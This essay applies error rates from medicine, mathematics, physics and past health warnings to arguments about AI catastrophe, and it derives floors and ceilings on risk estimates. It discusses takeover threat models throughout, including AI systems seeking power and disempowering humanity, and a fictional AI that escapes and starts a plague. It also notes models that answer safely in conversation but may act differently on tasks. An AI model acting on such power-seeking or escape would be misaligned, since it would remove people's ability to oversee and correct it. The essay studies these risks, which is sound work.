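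Herrera-Perez and colleagues (2019) searched 3,017 randomised trials in three leading medical journals and found 396 reversals, or 13%. Many of those trials tested new treatments and so couldn't reverse an established practice, which means the 13% isn't directly comparable with Prasad's 40%. Prasad's 146 reversals are 11% of all 1,344 articles that tested a new or established practice, so the two studies roughly agree.

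Neither figure is the share of all medical practices that are wrong. For medicine as a whole, 40% is probably too high, because researchers seldom spend millions on testing a practice that nobody doubts. A trial can also miss a real benefit, as a replication can. But the 40% figure is reliable for practices that somebody had reason to question, with a 95% interval of 35% to 45%.

The stent example matters outside medicine because it shows how often experts agree on an outcome they have inferred but not yet observed. Doctors were right about how the heart works and right that stents open arteries, but they wrongly inferred from this mechanism what would happen to patients. In the division Ord and colleagues use, this is closer to a model failure than a theory failure, and it should not count against P(T) for physics.

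### A range for each kind of claim

The table gives rough ranges for the chance that a claim is wrong in a way that matters for the question at hand, because these counts don't support a single failure rate for accepted science. The ranges are judgements based on the evidence above, and others could reasonably choose different ones.

| Kind of claim | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| A well-tested theory, in conditions like those of the tests | well under 1% |
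| An accepted theory, in conditions nobody has tested | 1% to 20% |
| An outcome that experts infer from a mechanism and have not observed | 20% to 50% |
| An account of what the world is ultimately made of | perhaps over 50% |

The lowest range comes from the enormous number of times people have used such theories without trouble, because counting theories can't establish a rate that small. In untested conditions, the lack of major failures in recent decades supports the lower end of the range, while Mizrahi's sample and Kelvin's estimate of the Sun's age support the upper end. The third range is based on evidence from medicine, and I would go near the top of it only when someone already has a specific reason for doubt. The pessimistic meta-induction is most convincing for the last range, but few risk estimates depend on questions such as what electrons ultimately are.

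The most useful evidence for revising these numbers is evidence of what happens under previously untested conditions, which the cosmic-ray argument for colliders tries to provide.

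## Whether these error rates apply to arguments about advanced AI

Cosmic rays let physicists see what happens in collisions more energetic than any a laboratory can produce. Nobody has a similar check for advanced AI because, as far as anyone knows, no planet has ever had machines that plan better than its inhabitants. People who ask whether such machines would cause a catastrophe therefore have to rely on arguments, mostly in prose.

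Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out the argument for danger as six premises about the years up to 2070:

1. People will be able to build, at a reasonable cost, AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as scientific research or military strategy), carry out plans, and understand what power would let them do.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and use these systems.
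3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do seek it but still look attractive to use.
4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage.
5. The problem will grow until humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

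Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, and multiplied them to get about 5%. By May 2022 he had raised this to over 10%. He called the original estimate "highly-unstable", and small changes to the premises do have a large effect. Raising the average probability of six premises from 61% to 68% doubles the result from about 5% to about 10%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are far more confident. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow AI systems by adjusting billions of numbers that nobody can interpret, and that systems trained to succeed come to pursue their own goals. They expect those goals to be strange, like the human craving for ice cream, which arose even though evolution selected only for survival and reproduction. They argue that a superintelligence,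 an AI smarter than all of humanity together, would then win any conflict with us. Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that Yudkowsky once told a journalist he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI.

Equally detailed arguments that AI will almost certainly not cause a catastrophe are harder to find. Critics tend to make a single objection. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, for example, compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Kraus offers several objections, including that engineers, unlike evolution, can pause training to run tests, and that a hostile AI would face resistance from billions of people and perhaps from other AI systems. These are good reasons to doubt a figure of 99.5%, but they don't bring the risk close to zero, and Kraus doesn't claim they do. Carlsmith's six premises would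 give a risk of one in a million if each had a probability of only 10%.

### Reasoning from checked science to unchecked prose

The simplest reason to apply error rates from science to these arguments is an *a fortiori* one, meaning that what holds for a strong case should hold even more for a weak one:

1. Published, checked scientific arguments have serious flaws at some rate r.
2. Arguments about advanced AI get less checking.
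3. Arguments that get less checking have serious flaws at least as often.
4. Therefore arguments about advanced AI have serious flaws at a rate of at least r.

Premise 1 is well supported, but r could be anywhere from about one in 1,000, which Ord and colleagues used, to one in three, which Lamport found in mathematics. The rates for flawed proofs and wrong models are more relevant here than those for retractions and failed replications, which mostly reflect misconduct and noisy data.

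Premise 2 was clearly true when Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, reviewed the published arguments that AI accidents could derail civilisation. These arguments came mainly from one book, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), and Yudkowsky's essays. Many researchers had dismissed these works, but hardly any experts had gone through them point by point. *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"*, a sympathetic reply, agreed that the field had "no good critics" and said this was because machine-learning researchers who thought the arguments were obviously wrong saw no point in spending time on them.

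Philosophers and reviewers have since written much more criticism of the AI arguments, so premise 2 is weaker than it was. But critics and defenders have mostly kept their positions, whereas a referee who finds a wrong step in a proof can usually convince the author. Garfinkel also pointed out that feedback is weak, because people trying to influence the distant future can't find out how well they are doing. Weak feedback matters more than the lack of formal peer review, since peer review catches only about a third of planted errors.

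Premise 3 isn't always true, because a field where nobody checks arguments can have a lower error rate than one where people do. Suppose 20% of arguments in the checked field start out flawed and checkers repair half of them, which leaves 10%. The unchecked field has a lower error rate if only 8% of its arguments start out flawed.

Arguments about advanced AI might be sounder than one would expect, for two reasons. They are often short, and an argument with six premises has fewer places for a mistake than a collider calculation with 30 steps. Some also reach modest conclusions, and an estimate of "somewhere around 5% or 10%" can still be roughly right despite mistakes that would invalidate an estimate of 99.5% or one in a million. However, there are few measurements to check these arguments against, and their key terms are vague. The inference that AI arguments are wrong at least as often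 as published science is therefore convincing for extreme conclusions in either direction and much less so for moderate ones.

### Finding a flaw when the terms are vague

Errors are harder to define in arguments about "misaligned" AI than in proofs, where mathematicians can usually agree on whether a step is wrong. Some writers call an AI misaligned if people would find its goals undesirable, while Carlsmith applies the word to unintended behaviour that comes from problems with a system's objectives. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that an AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned by such standards.

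In that weak sense, companies will almost certainly deploy misaligned AI, but nothing terrible follows from that. In a stronger sense, an AI is misaligned if it would accept humanity's disempowerment to achieve its other goals. Catastrophe is a real possibility if companies deploy such an AI, but the claim that they will needs far more evidence. An argument that works only by switching between the two senses is seriously flawed, even if each sentence is true in one of them.

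Thorstad finds a similar gap in *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different final goals would find the same things useful, such as resources and staying switched on. Applied to power, it can mean any of three claims:

- Power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would probably pursue power.
- A wide range of agents would probably pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

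The argument for catastrophe needs the claim that AI systems would disempower humanity in pursuit of power, which is harder to defend than the claim that power is useful. Thorstad notes that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replies to an earlier version of this critique and asks what we could predict about an agent if we knew nothing about its goals. Suppose one choice leads to outcome A, and another lets the agent pick later between B, C and D. Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, so there is a 75% chance that keeping three options open is better. If one choice left open 99 of 100 outcomes, there would be a 99% chance that it was better.

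Tarsney concludes that there is "at least an element of truth" in the idea that agents seek power by default. The prediction is strongest for an agent that has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. In many other situations, nobody can say which option gives more power without knowing something about the agent's goals. Real AI systems don't have random goals, because developers train them. Tarsney thinks it is unclear how hard it will be to train out unwanted tendencies.

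If Thorstad is right, an important step in Carlsmith's argument lacks enough support, though the conclusion could still be true. Carlsmith also gave his premises probabilities instead of asserting them, so his 5% already includes some doubt about that step. Readers who lower the figure again for the same doubt will go too low. P(¬A), the chance that the argument is flawed, should cover only problems that Carlsmith's probabilities leave out, such as a missing premise or a concept that doesn't fit the systems people build.

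Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, worries most about concepts of this kind. Many early arguments imagined a reasoning program unlike today's neural networks, and it isn't clear which of their concerns still apply. Sempere compares these arguments to a well-known one for taxing land, which holds that because the supply of land is fixed, a tax on its value supposedly can't distort anyone's decisions. That argument seems sound in theory but is less convincing once someone has to measure the value of a real plot.

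Sempere suggests that forecasters ask what probability a model gives, whether its concepts are robust enough to support a chain of inferences, and what the risk would be if they aren't. Ord and colleagues' formula uses the same inputs. Sempere estimated the probability of doom at roughly 10%, and thought that a probability of 70% or 80% within our lifetimes was "probably just incorrect".

Yudkowsky's co-author Soares has objected that splitting a catastrophe into many steps biases the estimate downwards. Sempere replies that long lists of premises may well produce low numbers partly because several things really have to go wrong first. Both explanations seem to deserve some weight. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) rejects this style of reasoning altogether, calling the imitation of mathematical rigour in moral and political arguments a pretence. That criticism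 applies to error rates for AI arguments as much as to the arguments themselves. Price answers a similar objection by pointing out that people who have to choose have nothing better to work with than rough probabilities.

### Conclusions that outlive their arguments

A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, as many theorems with broken proofs show. In *The statement "IABIED" is true*, Kendiukhov (2025) argues that the title claim of Yudkowsky and Soares's book holds even if most of the book is wrong.

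The reasons people give for worrying about AI have changed. Adamczewski's *A shift in arguments for AI risk* traces the early arguments to two assumptions: that it is hard to give an AI the right goals, and that one system's abilities will suddenly jump far ahead of all others. The jump explained why a single AI could overpower everyone, why people couldn't learn by trial and error, and why nobody would catch an AI hiding its intentions while it was still weak. Later writers such as Paul Christiano and Katja Grace dropped the assumption of a jump and argued that AI systems could spread gradually through the economy until human values no longer had much influence. Others worried about misuse, war between great powers, or competition that erodes what people value.

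Garfinkel calls this "justification drift" and considers it a warning sign. If people's interest in a conclusion stays constant while their reasons for it change, they may have wanted the conclusion all along. He admits that his own reasons have shifted too.

Carlsmith replies that the basic idea has hardly changed: advanced artificial agents would be very powerful, and if their objectives were bad, they might have reasons to disempower humans. A commenter on Adamczewski's post adds that the group's views may have changed because people who worried about misuse in 2010 have since joined the discussion, rather than because its members changed their minds. Another commenter thinks many people never considered a sudden jump likely, only likely enough to prepare for. These replies are reasonable, and a new argument doesn't show that an old one was wrong. But they mean that critics can spend years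 refuting an argument without affecting anyone's estimate.

The survival rate of 60% to 90% estimated for theorems would be too high here, because nobody has seen a small case of humanity losing control to machines. The sudden and gradual versions of the argument also assume that advanced AI systems will pursue goals of their own, so both would fail if that were false. The risks from misuse and war would remain, but Adamczewski says they are rarely existential in scale.

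Likewise, a reassuring conclusion can be true even if the argument for it is wrong. If superintelligence is much closer than Ng thought, his comparison with Mars fails, but AI could still be safe if its goals are easy to control.

### Bias towards alarm and towards reassurance

An error rate doesn't show which way the errors lean. Sempere suspects that AI arguments lean towards alarm because of who spends time on them. Someone who hears the case and puts the risk at one in a million will work on something else, while someone who is convinced may spend years improving the arguments. A forecaster quoted by Sempere compares this to Christian apologetics, which has many more full-time defenders than full-time critics, so the defenders always seem to have an answer. The same forecaster notes that defenders of evolution, who were right, built up a similar stock of answers to creationists. This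 selection is a reason to give less weight to the impression that one side wins most of the debates, but it isn't evidence that this side is wrong.

Other pressures push towards reassurance. Zwanenberg (2025) finds that regulators in several countries and periods have judged evidence unevenly, in ways that hide how much possible harm they could prevent. AI companies stand to lose a lot of money if governments restrict their products. But a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which Price criticises, suggested that talk of all-powerful machines helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. Because there are plausible pressures both ways, nobody can correct every estimate in the same direction.

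Price argues that the burden of proof should be heavier for those who dismiss the danger, because a missed catastrophe would do far more harm than a false alarm. This is a good rule for deciding what to do, but it doesn't make arguments for danger any less likely to be flawed.

### Past warnings about technology

Warnings that a product or technology is dangerous seem more like arguments about AI catastrophe than proofs do, and people have tried to count how many were false alarms. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms. They agreed that only four were: swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation and Southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease.

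The swine flu case shows how several plausible arguments can be wrong together. In January 1976, 12 soldiers at a US base caught a new strain related to the 1918 pandemic virus, and one died. New strains typically appeared at the end of one flu season and returned as an epidemic in the next. According to one theory, major epidemics came every 11 years, so the next was due in 1977. According to another, deadly strains returned after 60 or 70 years. No new strain had ever appeared without a major epidemic. The government set out to vaccinate the whole population and reached 40 million people, but the epidemic never came. Some people died because of the vaccination programme.

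The 4.5% figure (4 of 88 cases) can't be the rate at which warnings are false, because Hansen and Tickner counted a warning as false only if regulators had acted on it and scientists later had high confidence that there was no danger. About a third of the cases turned out to be real risks, and in about another third the evidence was still uncertain. They also left out alarms that regulators had ignored, including the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. That exclusion is reasonable in a study of over-regulation, but the vaccine claim is one of the clearest examples of a failed argument.

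The 88 cases also came from lists of supposed overreactions. Such lists leave out warnings that everybody now accepts, so false alarms could be more common in them than among warnings in general. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that an earlier version of the study used criteria that could label even non-existent risks as "real". For example, the earlier version treated regulators' deliberately cautious upper limits as true values, and uncertain statistical associations as proven causes.

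Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes a fairer sample. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University used decades of hindsight to judge the warnings in 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971, which an earlier researcher had collected. He found 18 were valid and 13 (42%) were not. With so few cases, the long-run share of false warnings could be anywhere from 25% to 61%. Warnings from scientists at recognised institutions were true more than twice as often as those from officials or campaigners, while the amount of hype made no difference. Mazur's book was also one of the main sources for Hansen and Tickner's list, so careful people can judge the same cases very differently.

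Most of these warnings were about ordinary harms that scientists could eventually measure. A warning that humanity will lose control of its machines can't be tested that way unless the event happens. The 42% also covers only warnings whose conclusions were false, so the share with flawed arguments was probably higher.

### Philosophy, forecasts and AI research

Arguments in philosophy are closer in form to the arguments about AI. Both are mostly prose, with disputed terms and no experiment to decide between them. Nobody has counted the flawed arguments in philosophy, but it is possible to work out a minimum. If philosophers publish ten arguments that a view is true and ten that it is false, at least ten of the 20 must be unsound. Similarly, an argument that AI will almost certainly kill everyone and an argument that it almost certainly won't can't both be sound. This reasoning doesn't apply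 to more moderate claims, because estimates of 5% and 15% can both be reasonable given the same evidence.

Past predictions about AI are a possible direct test. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) lists several of Yudkowsky's predictions that turned out to be wrong or overconfident. Yudkowsky had expected nanotechnology to cause extinction in the near future, and his own team to be able to build human-level AI before 2010. He was also confident that AI would advance in a sudden jump in one place, without much computing power. By late 2026, several companies had reached similar capabilities through many releases and an enormous amount of computing power.

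People who expected slow progress have done badly as well. In 2023 Sempere gave a 40% chance that systems like those in Carlsmith's first premise would be feasible by 2070. AI agents now carry out long plans and solve open problems in mathematics, so 40% looks much too low. Ord had written in *The Precipice* (quoted in *Failures in technology forecasting?*) that scientists' confident dismissals of a technology are a reason to doubt it, but not "to bet our lives against it".

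Yudkowsky and Soares's book also tells a story about how a catastrophe might unfold. An AI called Sable finishes training able to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, then escapes and starts a plague. Kraus objected that a world with such an AI would almost certainly have serious safety testing and regulation by then. But the story is an illustration and not a dated forecast, so it can't be scored as right or wrong.

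None of this gives a usable error rate. Garfinkel chose Yudkowsky's failures to make a point, and forecasters' own records are no better for this purpose. Luu quotes the claim that the futurist Ray Kurzweil was right in 86% of 147 predictions. That figure counts as right 12 predictions that were off by a year or two, and counting them as wrong lowers it to 78%. A forecaster can also raise the score by adding easy predictions.

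Research on AI safety has no comparable count of findings that later turned out to be wrong. The best-known dispute is about what a 2021 theorem means. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in a certain mathematical model, most possible goals favour keeping options open. Tarsney objects that the model assumes a specific kind of goal, in which an agent adds up rewards over time and gives less weight to later ones. Thorstad argues that the theorem doesn't show that AI systems would disempower humanity.

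Experiments raise a similar problem. Researchers trained a simple AI agent to open chests with keys, and in places with plenty of keys it collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts the result but doubts that it applies to language models, which can explain why hoarding keys would be a mistake. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, and it refused. This is weak evidence too, because an AI can give the right answer in a conversation and still behave differently when it has a task to finish. Both sides are extrapolating from systems much less capable than the ones they disagree about, which could be what Ord and colleagues call a model failure.

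### Choosing between the classes

| Class | Vetting | Feedback | Formality | Novelty | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published proofs | Referees, later users | Contradictions, counterexamples | High | Moderate | About a third flawed in one sample |
| Engineering risk estimates | Expert reviews | Accidents and near misses | High | Moderate | True risk perhaps 3 to 10 times the estimate |
| Collider safety arguments | Several competing teams | Very little | High | High | Mistakes in all four main analyses |
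| Health warnings, 1948–1971 | Scientists and regulators | Decades of data | Moderate | Moderate | 42% false |
| Philosophical arguments | Journals and critics | Almost none | Mostly low | Varies | At least half unsound where evenly split |
| Technology forecasts | Little | Slow but clear | Low | High | No reliable rate |
| Arguments about AI catastrophe | Some critics, little agreement | Almost none before the event | Low | Very high | Unknown |

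The lack of feedback probably raises the expected error rate most. Novelty comes next, because a concept that worked for past technology may not fit an AI that makes plans. Informal wording makes it easier to miss when a word changes meaning, though short arguments partly make up for this by having fewer steps. Limited vetting probably matters least.

An AI catastrophe is also an outcome that people have inferred from a mechanism and never observed. The evidence from medicine suggested that claims of that kind fail 20% to 50% of the time. Health warnings and philosophical arguments suggest a rate in the upper part of that range or somewhat above it. It therefore seems reasonable to put the chance that a detailed argument about AI catastrophe has a serious flaw at 20% to 60%, whether the argument is alarming or reassuring. This is a judgement, and someone who gave more weight to published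 proofs could defend a narrower range around one third. The chance is towards the top of the 20% to 60% range for arguments for near-certainty, and towards the bottom for an estimate like Carlsmith's, which is a weaker claim and already allows for doubt about each premise.

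## What floor the error rates set on estimates of AI catastrophe

Published estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe range from near zero to near certainty, but many of them answer different questions. The best-known survey asked AI researchers in 2023 how likely future AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 respondents gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers between 0% and 70%. The organisers tried four wordings, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* on their methods gives a median of 5% for three and 10% for the fourth.

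In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a tournament that Hadshar describes. In it, 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) and 89 experts forecast a range of catastrophes. The experts put the risk from AI roughly ten times as high as the superforecasters did. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the institute surveyed a panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026 about the risk of a catastrophe, caused by AI, that kills within five years more than 10% of the people alive. The median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid.

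Estimates are much higher when the threshold for catastrophe is lower. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about outcomes such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They thought that if business continued as usual, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing an outcome that bad by 2030. A bad hurricane can cost $100 billion, so these figures can't be used as estimates of the chance of extinction.

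Individuals' estimates also vary in wording. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio's 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic", which need not mean that everyone dies. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collect several other individuals' estimates. The two group estimates furthest apart in the table come from a Forecasting Research Institute project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI.

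| Who | When | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 5% (median) |
| Expert panel, slow AI progress | mid-2026 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% (median) |
| Expert panel, rapid AI progress | mid-2026 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% (median) |
| Sceptical forecasters | 2024 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% |
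| Concerned experts | 2024 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | Extinction within ten years | over 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI | by October 2026 | Extinction, no deadline | about 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | September 2026 | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | reportedly 70% |
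| Eliezer Yudkowsky | by 2025 | AI kills him | 99.5% |

Famous people's estimates are a poor guide to what the field thinks. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* because they suspected that a few powerful voices were dominating the public debate with extreme promises and threats. Group estimates also need checking. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its report introducing the expert panel because it had presented forecasts of what panellists would answer as if they were ordinary probabilities.

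### Developers' reports

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the company's Claude models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic reached almost the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6, in a report that left out harm people cause on purpose. In April 2026 it called the risk from its Mythos Preview model very low but higher than for previous models.

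By August the rating had gone up to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to its "increased uncertainty" after incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. The company had become less sure that its argument was sound, so it raised its estimate of the risk, which is the effect Ord and colleagues describe.

None of these ratings includes a number, so nobody can compare them with a floor. They also cover particular models over a short period, so a very low risk from today's Claude is compatible with a 20% risk from all AI by 2100.

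### Floors and ceilings

The floor is the chance that an argument is flawed, P(¬A), times the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, P(X|¬A). The table gives the floor for nine combinations of these two probabilities.

| Chance the argument is flawed | 0.1% risk if flawed | 1% risk if flawed | 10% risk if flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 6% | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 170 |
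| 30% | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 330 | 1 in 33 |

The 0.1% row matches the low end of the range that Cokol's group derived from retractions. That is a reasonable guess for published science as a whole, but far too low for an argument about AI. The 6% row matches the share of mathematics preprints with a false main theorem that needed reworking. That share counts only false conclusions, so the rate of flawed proofs must be higher. The 30% row is the best one to use here because it is close to Lamport's figure of one third for mathematics papers and falls within the 20% to 60% suggested earlier for detailed arguments about AI, although nobody has measured an error rate for such arguments.

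With a 30% chance of a flaw and a 10% risk if there is one, an argument that puts the catastrophe at one in a million leaves the reader at about 3%:

(0.7 × 10⁻⁶) + (0.3 × 0.1) ≈ 0.03

An argument that gives 10% leaves the reader at exactly 10%, because the reader would believe the same thing without it:

(0.7 × 0.1) + (0.3 × 0.1) = 0.1

And an argument that gives 99% leaves the reader at about 72%:

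(0.7 × 0.99) + (0.3 × 0.1) ≈ 0.72

So the doubt sets a ceiling as well as a floor. Even an argument that makes catastrophe certain can't take this reader above

1 − P(¬A) × (1 − P(X|¬A)) = 1 − (0.3 × 0.9) = 73%

Whatever an argument concludes, this reader's estimate of catastrophe ends up between 3% and 73%. The drop from 99% to 72% multiplies the chance of avoiding catastrophe by 28, from 1% to 28%, though it may look mild next to a rise from one in a million to 3%.

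A 30% chance that an argument is flawed moves a reader's estimate 30% of the way from the argument's number to what they would believe without the argument. For someone who would put the risk at 90% if the argument failed, an argument for 99% gives an estimate of about 96%, and an argument for one in a million gives about 27%. Doubt about an argument can therefore raise or lower an estimate of catastrophe, depending on what the reader would believe without it.

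Yudkowsky's 99.5% is above the 73% ceiling, and the sceptical forecasters' 0.12% is below the 3% floor. To keep his estimate while allowing a 30% chance that his argument is flawed, Yudkowsky would have to think catastrophe over 98% likely even if the argument is flawed. With the same 30% doubt about the case for safety, the sceptical forecasters would have to put the risk at no more than 0.4% if that case failed. Both positions are coherent, but each needs a second argument that justifies as much confidence as the first, and that argument could be flawed too.

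Using 10% for P(X|¬A) with both kinds of argument is a simplification. The probability should probably be higher when an argument for safety fails, since the arguments for danger remain, than when an argument for danger fails, since there are still other reasons for reassurance.

### Where the remaining risk could come from

One could estimate P(X|¬A) from how rarely humans have come close to dying out. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years. If the risk had been constant, surviving that long would rule out, with 95% confidence, a risk above about one in 100,000 per year, or 0.1% per century. With a 30% chance of a flaw, the floor would be at most about one in 3,300.

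But that record is about asteroids, volcanoes and disease, and for nearly all of it nobody had a technology that could plausibly kill everyone. Starting the count in 1945, with the first nuclear weapons, leaves 81 years of survival. By the same method, those years rule out only risks above 3.6% per year, or 97% per century. Changing the starting date therefore raises the limit from 0.1% to 97% per century. For machines that plan better than people, there are no years to count, and as with the colliders, only survivors can examine the record.

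The record of new technologies has a similar problem. Suppose a historian lists 100 major inventions, from the steam engine to gene editing, none of which caused extinction. The 95% upper limit on the chance of extinction is then about 3% per invention. This is a good reason to doubt anyone who starts from 50%, but it doesn't establish whether the chance is closer to 3% or 0.003%. The limit also applies to AI only if AI resembles the other inventions, which the two sides dispute.

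Expert estimates are a more useful size, at 2% to 10% from the panel and 5% from the researchers. But the experts formed their views partly from the arguments under examination, and an estimate that someone got from Carlsmith is a poor guide to the risk if Carlsmith's argument fails. None of these surveys asked what people would believe if the main argument turned out to be wrong, which would be a better question for this purpose.

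Agreement between estimates doesn't make them more reliable if they share a source. Kauk asked 241 language models the 2023 survey question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, a much narrower spread than among the researchers. But the models' answers add almost no evidence beyond the human surveys. Surveys, experts or forecasters were mentioned in 18% of the models' explanations, and Kauk thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what humans have written.

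Most of the disagreement about AI is over P(X|¬A). If we use the two groups' figures from the table, 20% and 0.12%, for this probability, and both groups accept a 30% chance that the case for safety is flawed, the floors are 6% and 0.036%, which differ by a factor of 167. Moving the chance of a flaw across its whole range, from 20% to 60%, changes the floor by only a factor of three.

Better data on errors can't close that gap, because they measure how often arguments fail, and P(X|¬A) is the probability of catastrophe when one does. Mathematicians can study the equivalent question, how often a theorem is true despite a flawed proof, because somebody eventually settles whether the theorem is true.

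Past cases don't show how often a flawed safety calculation ends in disaster either, because the rate depends largely on how the flaws were discovered. Engineers learned that the *Challenger* and Castle Bravo predictions were wrong from the disasters themselves, so the rate among such cases would be nearly 100%. It would be nearly zero among cases like the collider papers, where physicists found the mistakes by reading and no disaster followed.

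Evidence about AI itself could change the estimate. In the 2026 panel, forecasters disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to impose protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. If they would, a failed safety argument is much less dangerous, because people would have a chance to correct it. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI causes an event that kills at least 50 people or costs $100 billion by 2050, so governments may well face such a disaster.

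### Counting the same doubt twice

The formula applies to the probability an argument gives if it is sound. Someone's final estimate may already allow for mistakes, and correcting it again would count the same doubt twice. Suppose a sceptic has an argument that the risk is practically zero, allows a 30% chance that it is flawed, and puts the risk at 0.4% in that case. The sceptic's estimate is 0.12%. A reader who gives this figure another 30% chance of being wrong, and assumes a 10% risk if it is, gets 3.1%. A second reader who corrects that answer in the same way gets 5.2%, and further corrections bring it ever closer to 10%, whatever the sceptic's original estimate was.

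The survey answers and most of the individual estimates above are supposed to be final, so it would be wrong to apply the formula to them without checking how people arrived at them. An answer of exactly 0% is an exception, since it leaves no room for a mistake. At least one in 20 researchers in the 2023 survey seem to have answered 0%, though some may have rounded down.

Carlsmith's 5% estimate already allows for doubt about each premise, so it needs correcting only for doubt about the framework as a whole. If there is a 20% chance that the framework is flawed, and the risk is 10% if it is, the estimate rises to 6%. For moderate estimates, the correction is smaller than the uncertainty in the numbers used to calculate it.

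### Imagined dangers

A floor seems to apply to any imaginable danger. Suppose someone claims that a new telescope will provoke hostile aliens. Astronomers have good reasons to dismiss this, but there might be a 1% chance that their reasons are flawed. If the risk in that case were also 1%, the floor would be one in 10,000, which would make building telescopes look reckless.

Philosophers call the general problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger asks a man for his wallet and promises him an enormous reward tomorrow. However little the man believes the stranger, a large enough promise would make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

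Price accepts that this is a reasonable worry about his "big bang, low bar" principle, which says that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can ignore it. He answers that the worry isn't relevant to AI, because the probabilities people claim there are "very far from tiny". That answer is incomplete, since a mugger can claim a high probability too. His stronger answer is that any practical response has to rely on the expertise of those raising the concern.

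Humanity can go extinct only once, so the probabilities that each danger causes the extinction can't add up to more than 100%. If 10,000 invented dangers each had a floor of one in 10,000, extinction would be certain. P(X|¬A) must therefore be extremely small for nearly all of them. A high value needs a specific reason, such as a plausible mechanism or independent experts who take the danger seriously, and AI has both. In the 2026 panel's scenario of rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance that *any* cause kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100, compared with 10% for AI. That leaves roughly five percentage points for everything else, including nuclear war and pandemics.

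### Whether a small floor should change anything

Price suggests using commercial aviation's rate of one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. Even the lowest of the nine floors in the table, one in a million, is ten times that limit.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the aviation rate is per flight, and it isn't clear what counts as a flight in AI. If it is the release of a model, 1,000 releases at Price's limit would carry a total risk of about one in 10,000. If it is the whole development of AI, the total risk can be no more than one in 10 million. Second, if no argument about AI can show that a system meets a limit of one in 10 million, even the safest system would fail, and the limit would be of little use to a regulator.

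A decision also depends on what people would lose by holding back AI. With eight billion people alive, a one in a million risk amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, leaving aside future generations. Delaying a medical advance could easily cause more deaths than that. A 3% risk amounts to 240 million expected deaths, and very few benefits would justify it. Going ahead carefully is therefore compatible with the risk in the top-left corner of the table but not with the risk in the bottom-right, and P(X|¬A) accounts for much of the difference between the two.

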